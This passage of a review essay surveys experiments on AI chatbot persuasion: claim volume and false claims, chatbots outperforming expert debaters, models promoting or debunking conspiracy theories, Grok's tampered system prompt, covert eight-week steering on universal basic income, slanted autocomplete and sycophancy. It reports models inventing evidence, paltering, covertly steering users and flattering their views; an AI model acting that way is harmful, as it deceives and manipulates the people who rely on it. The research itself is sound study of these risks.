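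Under the information prompt, a smaller share of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, but the number of accurate claims rose. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under this prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Multiplying these counts by the accuracy rates gives a rough estimate that one person heard at most 8 accurate claims and about 2 inaccurate ones without the information prompt, and about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate ones with it. The prompt therefore gave her about twice as much true information and more than four times as much false information, with nothing to indicate which claims were true.

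Hackenburg and colleagues think the falsehoods were more probably a by-product of making many claims than the cause of the persuasion. When they told a large version of Llama 3.1 to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. This test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing conditions with the same total number of claims gives stronger evidence, since those with more false claims did not persuade more. The falsehoods may have appeared because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of well-established ones.

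To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues picked the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training and prompt looked most promising. These moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among those who had started out disagreeing. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate. The July 2025 preprint gave the last three figures as 26.5 points, 22.1 claims and 29.7%. In the version that *Science* accepted, the researchers also explain that the 76,977 participants were 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. None of the changes affects the conclusions.

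### Real elections

Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect previously measured for traditional campaign advertisements. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

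Here too the chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence, and they became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones.

The American result supports a more modest claim than the one in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, which suggests that chatbots could replace door knocks and phone banks. People already held firm views of both candidates, and a shift of 3.9 points would leave most of the likely Trump voters still preferring Trump. The larger effects in Canada and Poland suggest that chatbots can move people more where opinions are less fixed, as they usually are on policy questions.

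### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either a person or a model, without being told which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best human persuaders in most groups and let the debaters choose the issues.

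| Persuaders | Preparation | Movement compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | The tournament itself, about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, 4 of them world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
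| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI models | A prompt to provide information | 13 to 14 points |

No individual was more persuasive than the AI. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, for a debater who had used a coaching tool. The tool let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Coached debaters made slightly more claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

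The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made its replies shorter and slower. Debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers limited one group of models to about 55 words per reply, sent after a 92-second wait. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, and it made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

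This is stronger evidence that volume matters than the comparison of prompts, because the researchers restricted the AI's output directly. But they changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer words from that of more time. The number of claims also isn't the only thing that matters. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five claims per conversation. They still persuaded people as well as a slowed-down AI that made about twelve. Either each extra claim adds less persuasion than the one before, or good debaters persuade more with each claim.

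Participants can change a rating without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but a chatbot can have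 many conversations with the same person, and nobody knows yet whether their effects add up.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Policy views cannot be scored as right or wrong, so the experiments on policy show that attitudes moved but not whether anyone ended up further from the truth. Conspiracy theories provide a better test of that, because most are false.

This research began with debunking. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. A chatbot argued against the theory with some of them, and their belief fell by about 20% on average. The reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. The study suggested instead that believers had rarely seen good evidence about their particular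 theory.

*Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the study it published. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the screening of participants in the published analysis did not match the paper's description, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis and report that its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating that analysis when it issued the notice. However, later experiments have reproduced the effect, so the case for debunking no longer depends on that dataset.

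*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans, expanding on an earlier version titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false.

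In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version, with its safeguards, had almost the same effect, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. The researchers had allowed it to invent evidence, and 23% of its claims in support of the theories were false.

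On average, then, debunking conspiracy theories was no more persuasive than promoting them. But debunking was more likely to produce large changes in belief. In the first study, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far. Compared with people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory, those who heard the case for one nevertheless rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, said they had heard more new information, and found the chatbot less adversarial and no more biased.

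Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, but only slightly reduced its power to debunk them. The drop in promotion came partly from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it was free to lie. This remaining effect came largely from paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, which fact-checkers find hard to catch because no single statement is wrong.

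This result complicates the idea that only the number of claims matters. Counting both sides of the argument together, GPT-4o made 12.6 substantive claims per conversation without the accuracy instruction and 12.0 with it, but it was much less successful at promoting false theories when given the instruction. A false claim may persuade as well as an equally forceful true one, but few forceful true claims support a false conclusion.

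The fourth study tested whether newer models would refuse to promote conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory or declined, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Companies have since replaced these models, but the result shows that a company could build a highly capable chatbot that resists such instructions, and that most had not done so by early 2026.

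Corrections also worked. After the chatbot had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The result is encouraging, but few corrections outside a laboratory arrive within minutes, come with an admission that the first source may have lied, and draw on a full transcript of what it said.

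The conversations affected public statements differently from beliefs. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant, and there was no detectable change with Gemini. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation.

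### Arguing back

Persuasion also depends on how much the person being persuaded resists. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments Tomaino ran with S. Jung, in which people discussed matters of opinion such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human participant, but a language model wrote every reply and always argued against the participant's first opinion. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

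When Tomaino asked people why, many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. Their reasoning makes sense if the aim is to convince the AI, but a user who challenges a persuasive chatbot may also find out which of its claims hold up. Someone who sees no point in arguing gives up a good way of directing her own inquiry.

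The evidence is mixed on whether people respond differently to a message when they think it comes from an AI. Tormala and Lu found that people are more receptive to an opposing message when they think an AI wrote it, because they expect an AI to be better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them (Stanford University, 2025). *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which debunking worked just as well when people thought the chatbot was human. The results may differ because of the subject. There is hardly any evidence about the best time to exercise, so the outcome may depend on a person's willingness to argue, whereas a detailed rebuttal of a conspiracy theory may work whoever delivers it.

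Experience with AI may make people harder for a chatbot to persuade. Across their four studies, Costello and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent users of AI moved less. The researchers did not assign anyone to use AI often, so some other difference between frequent and infrequent users may explain the result. But it fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that people who expect a chatbot to be slanted correct for the slant.

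### Did people weigh the claims?

All these experiments assign people a conversation and compare attitudes or choices afterwards. The results show that people changed their minds and, for conspiracy theories, whether they moved towards the truth, but not whether they kept control over the change. Hackenburg and colleagues list three reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. People are responding to reasons in the first two cases, but in the third they would have been persuaded just as much by an equally long list of much weaker claims.

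Some of the findings suggest that people couldn't keep up with the claims. In the expert study, the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt the partner had lied (0.05), and people's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. An AI that makes 37 claims in the study's typical 14 minutes makes one every 23 seconds, including the time the other person spends typing. At that rate, even a careful reader can't check the claims and can only judge whether they sound right.

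Other findings suggest that people did respond to the content. Under the accuracy instruction, the chatbot was less persuasive when arguing for false theories, although it made almost as many claims. The slowed-down AI, with its short messages and 92-second waits, still moved people by roughly 10 points, about 70% of its full-speed effect. So most of the effect didn't depend on overwhelming people with claims, unless a dozen were already too many. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the debunking conversation, and the effect persisted through most of the changes.

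These experiments are limited evidence about everyday use, because researchers paid the participants and chose the chatbot's goal, and often the subject as well. In everyday use, which a later eight-week field experiment studied, people usually choose what to ask and can stop when they like. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would voluntarily sit through long political arguments with a chatbot.

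One participant in Costello and colleagues' second study gave a 49% probability that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, the participant's estimate rose to 99%. After the correction, it fell to 10%. The final belief was more accurate than the first, and the participant had changed it in response to better information. But someone who simply agreed with whichever chatbot had spoken last would have given the same ratings as someone who weighed each case.

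## Can AI steer beliefs in everyday use without people noticing?

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. This is the false claim that someone is organising the extermination of white people there. Gold, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot brought up 'white genocide' in unrelated queries*, reports that people had asked about baseball players and fish, and that one had asked it to talk like a pirate. When another user asked how many times the broadcaster HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then added a paragraph on South Africa, which Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on 'white genocide' in South Africa* (2025) reproduces. Grok wrote that courts and experts attribute attacks on farms to general crime, but ended "skeptical of both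 narratives". This presented the claim as one side of an open question, though it didn't endorse it.

xAI blamed a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts ahead of every conversation and that users don't normally see. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that the company did not say who. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI added that the change had circumvented its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

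People noticed within hours because the remarks were off topic and Grok posted its replies publicly on X, where anyone could compare them. A more careful instruction would apply only when the subject fitted the conversation, and users of a private app couldn't see what the chatbot told other people.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested an instruction of this kind. They built their own chatbot platform, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to do small weekly tasks on it, such as planning a trip, to get them used to it. Participants who already used another chatbot could import their preferences.

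The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group, 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but ended with one openly persuasive conversation about UBI, like those in the experiments on assigned conversations.

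The hidden instruction told the model to watch for conversations that touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. Only in those conversations could it explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. A second model checked each insertion, and the platform deleted closing paragraphs that sounded forced.

The table gives effects on familiar scales and in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

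| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes to UBI | 0.034 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
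| Typical length of the chatbot's remarks on UBI | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and none of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected it. Even the upper end of its range is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

### Waiting for an opening

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group, whose views the chatbot was supposed to change, to see it mention universal basic income (UBI). After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested questions about money to the home page for users in all three groups. The share rose to 60%, but the other 40% never saw the chatbot mention UBI. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

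The 0.034 figure is therefore an average that includes many people whom the chatbot never tried to persuade. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who heard an argument because of it, its average effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the overall average but a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so lack of exposure explains only part of the gap.

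Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas someone in the covert group might have read their two sentences about UBI a month before the survey. Among people who had an opening for a UBI conversation in the 24 hours before the survey, the same calculation gives 0.14, though this is only a rough guide because they were not a random sample. Nobody knows how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured with GPT-4o, about 0.13 to 0.15 would have remained after a month. The tenfold difference in the headline result therefore probably exaggerates the difference in lasting influence.

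Repeating the persuasive mentions did not clearly make them more effective. Velez and colleagues used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings later received an average of 1.87 persuasive mentions, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

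Some people did notice. The covert group agreed slightly more than the control group that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that covertly steered its customers would risk losing them. The evidence for that is thin, because the covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks. However, the researchers were paying them to keep talking.

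### When people were already on the subject

A side experiment on the same platform had a quite different result. In July 2026, before the UBI study began, Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with one of two randomly assigned versions of the chatbot. One version had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the other gave a balanced account. People who used the first version moved 0.168 standard deviations further towards its position than people who used the second. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, and after nine weeks it was about 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

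The instruction told the model to leave out harms and to word its web searches to find evidence of benefits. This is close to the factual sycophant, except that the model selected evidence to support a fixed conclusion instead of the user's own. People's views shifted most on whether heavy use harms young people and whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. The second is partly a belief about what research has found, which a chatbot could easily distort by showing people only one side.

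Velez and colleagues treat this side experiment as closer to open persuasion because they told participants what to discuss. But the chatbot concealed its aim here too, and it still had about five times the effect of the covert argument about UBI, so concealment alone can't explain why the UBI argument did so little. In the side experiment, people were already talking about the subject, and the chatbot could argue at length. The comparison is loose because the topics differ and the researchers did not preregister the side experiment, but it suggests that covert influence is much easier once the user is already discussing the relevant subject.

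This also limits what the main experiment can show. It tested a chatbot that slips a subject into other conversations, so it provides less evidence about one that gives a slanted answer when someone asks what a basic income would cost. People don't ask such questions often. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have a political one about every twelve days, although a few people keen on politics probably have most of them.

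The study also tested only one issue, UBI, which the researchers chose because few Americans hold firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about work and money. They expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects. Payment probably raised exposure, since people earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. They also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive content. Other features of the design may have led the study to understate the effect. The instruction was deliberately mild, and the researchers didn't use post-training, which Hackenburg and colleagues had found could make a model considerably more persuasive. A company that trained its chatbot to persuade might have a larger effect, but at a greater risk of getting caught.

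### Finishing the user's sentences

Writing assistants can suggest the next few words without being asked. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on whether such assistants can change opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey text, which the writer could accept word by word or ignore.

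People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for it, and those with a critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue against it. The assistant also affected what they said they believed. In a later survey, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Stated opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

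Laziness explains only part of the assistant's influence. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. The assistant had more influence on the posts of people who rushed, but those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still leaned toward its view.

Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose views matched it, 10% said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with only 30% of those whose views it contradicted. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told AIhub (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

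Sterling Williams-Ceci, with Naaman, Jakesch and others, has since repeated the finding with newer models and more topics. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. That is about as far as the open conversation moved people on UBI, although the questions and samples differ. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less than those of people who saw the arguments as suggestions.

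About 30% of the people shown suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions still shifted. This finding is less certain than the main result, because people who refuse every suggestion may differ in other ways from a randomly chosen control group.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance and then had them write about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants with a biased assistant again moved towards its side, while those without one did not. Roughly three-quarters of the participants who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others straight afterwards; "Nothing helped,"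 Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

The failure of the warnings seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that people who expect a slant correct for it. Perhaps people correct for slant only in claims they treat as coming from someone else. Once a writer has worked a suggestion into her own paragraph, it may no longer seem like something the assistant told her. However, the experiments were not designed to find the mechanism, and they measured opinions only shortly after writing.

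### Why a suggestion may work where a remark did not

A biased writing assistant can influence someone writing about the death penalty every time she pauses, without doing anything conspicuous, because she has already chosen the topic. The covert chatbot, by contrast, inserted one or two sentences into occasional conversations about other topics, and users had no particular reason to think about those sentences.

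People writing with an AI assistant may still be working out what to say when its suggestions appear. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written with an opinionated assistant, playing back a recording of each session to help them recall it. Many said that the suggestions arrived before they had finished a thought. One trained writer said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Judging a suggested sentence takes less effort than composing one, and people often accepted a suggestion simply because they didn't disagree with it. One participant had meant to write mostly about the good side of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong".

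A writer can reject the wording of a suggestion and still take up its subject in her own words, which may explain how the assistant could influence people who accepted none of its suggestions. In 1,291 writing sessions, Bhat and colleagues found that seeing suggestions on a subject strongly predicted writing about it, even when they counted only the text people had typed themselves. Some of that correlation must arise because an assistant that continues a writer's text tends to suggest things she was already writing about. The randomised experiments are better evidence than this correlation that suggestions change opinions, and the interviews are better evidence of how they do so.

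The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could delete or edit anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them. These studies show that people can lose some control over an inquiry while feeling fully in control. Like the experiments on policy views, the studies don't show whether anyone's beliefs became less accurate.

But the researchers chose the topics and paid people to write about them, as in the experiments with assigned conversations. Outside the laboratory, the effect would depend on how often the suggestions lean one way and how often people write political opinions with autocomplete on. Most email is about other things, such as meetings.

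### Is attention the bottleneck?

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, doubts that persuasive AI will change politics as much as many people fear. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is much harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Chatbots cost very little to run, so most of the $48 to $75 is presumably spent on reaching voters.

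Some evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes campaigns that used chatbots to text voters, sometimes to change their minds. Each system could hold thousands of conversations a day. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

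Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But many things affect an election, and that error could easily have hidden an AI effect of a point or so in either direction. He also points to OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations reached a sizable real audience, but such a report can include only the operations that OpenAI caught.

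In all these cases, someone has to interrupt people to reach them. A company doesn't have to do that if people already open its chatbot or word processor every day. Velez and colleagues' experiment shows that the company may still struggle to get attention for the subject it cares about, because users mostly want to talk about something else. A biased autocomplete has less trouble reaching people and getting their attention for that subject, but only when they write about it.

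### Could small effects add up?

Even a tiny effect might matter if it reached enough people. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania".

As a rough calculation, if 6 million people vote in a state, a third of them use the same chatbot, and covert argument changes the votes of 1% of those users, as it did in the hypothetical UBI vote, then 20,000 votes would change. But the 1% applies to people the chatbot was arguing against, so if half the users already support the favoured side, only about 10,000 votes would change. The true effect could also easily be zero, and the 1% estimate comes from an issue on which views are unusually easy to change. Velez and colleagues accept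 that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

The calculation also assumes that the chatbot pushes everyone in the same direction. People's ordinary biases partly cancel out across a population, but a slant built into one widely used chatbot would not, which is one reason it matters how few companies own these chatbots. If several popular chatbots leaned in different directions, their slants would partly cancel out too.

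Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that autocomplete shifted people's views in two experiments covering five different subjects, so its influence isn't limited to one topic. But the experiments described here don't show whether such effects add up across topics, because none gave the same people a slant on many subjects at once. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers on many subjects would leave more evidence, because outsiders could ask it the same questions every month and look for changes.

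The evidence on whether repeated exposure strengthens the effect in one person is mixed. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They did so about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and over 300 rounds their own judgements became more biased. But judging ambiguous faces hundreds of times in a row is very different from forming a political opinion. In the UBI experiment, even the users with the most predicted openings heard fewer than two arguments each in eight weeks, too few to tell whether many more would have changed their minds.

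## What happens to beliefs when a chatbot agrees with its user?

A sycophantic chatbot gives users reasons for the views they express, so it may defend a basic income to one user and criticise it to the next. A persuader instead starts with a conclusion, such as support for a basic income, and tries to bring people to it.

Suppose a woman thinks her sister behaved selfishly over their mother's birthday. She describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which agrees that her sister sounds selfish. If the chatbot would have agreed with her whatever had happened, the likelihood ratio of its reply is 1, and she shouldn't change her credence. But the reply feels like a second opinion, and if she treats it as an independent judgement, she counts her own opinion twice. Looking for an agenda, as she might with a propagandist, won't help her here, because the chatbot's only slant is towards her.

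### A guessing game

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths work out what happens when a Bayesian user makes this mistake repeatedly. As in the simulated conversations about vaccines, the probability that she voices a hypothesis is proportional to her credence in it, but this chatbot always gives her an example that fits the hypothesis she voices.

If 1,000 such users each give one explanation a 70% chance and its rival 30%, an honest source would eventually lead nearly all of them to the true explanation. With the sycophantic source, each user becomes more certain, but their average credence in the first explanation stays at 70% however long they talk. About 700 end up almost sure of the first explanation and 300 of the second, whichever is true.

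To test this, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind them. Here the rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. If the chatbot then offers 8-10-12, that looks like strong evidence for the narrower rule. There are 125,000 ordered triples of even numbers up to 100, and only 48 of them go up by two. A chatbot picking at random from the triples that fit the rule would therefore be about 2,600 times as likely to pick 8-10-12 if the rule were the narrower one as it would be if the rule were "all even". But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 to suit the player's guess, it was equally likely to do so under either rule, so the example is no evidence for the guess.

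The researchers had 557 people play three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round, players stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The researchers randomly assigned how the chatbot chose each sequence after the first.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
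| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With no special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Five times as many people found the rule when they were given random sequences, and those who didn't find it learned that their first guess was wrong. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised players' thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone doesn't seem to have been what kept people from finding it.

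More people dropped out of the random group than any other, perhaps because they were annoyed at being wrong. Even if all the dropouts are counted as failures, about a quarter of that group found the rule. A more serious gap is that nobody played without a chatbot. Wason's players chose their own test sequences and mostly proposed ones that fitted their guesses, so people may do just as badly alone. The default chatbot may also have taken a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it, in which case its responses came from misunderstanding the game rather than from flattery.

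### Opinions and decisions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with the ordinary chatbot, one with a version instructed to validate their views, and one with a version instructed to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

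Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning one had the opposite effect. People who talked to the validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others agreed or disagreed without giving any. The one-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. This is consistent with the guessing game, where the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. Learning to discount praise such as "What a great question!" may therefore protect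 users only against the less important part of sycophancy.

These results come from chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in the same experiments had no effect on attitudes. Their own experiment tests the effect of ordinary sycophancy by comparing a standard chatbot with no chatbot. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or what someone owes in tax. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away or, before deciding, talked to the standard chatbot or to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

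The standard chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic one narrowed it by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap. On questions with a right answer, the standard chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

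Sycophancy still did harm in this experiment, by depriving people of information they would otherwise have received. A chatbot can explain how to calculate a tax bill even while it encourages someone's first guess, so a slanted answer is often better than none. In the guessing game, the chatbot could offer only examples, and examples chosen to fit the person's guess didn't help. I therefore expect sycophancy to do the most damage where the chatbot has little information beyond what the user has told it, as when someone describes a quarrel.

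### Who was in the wrong?

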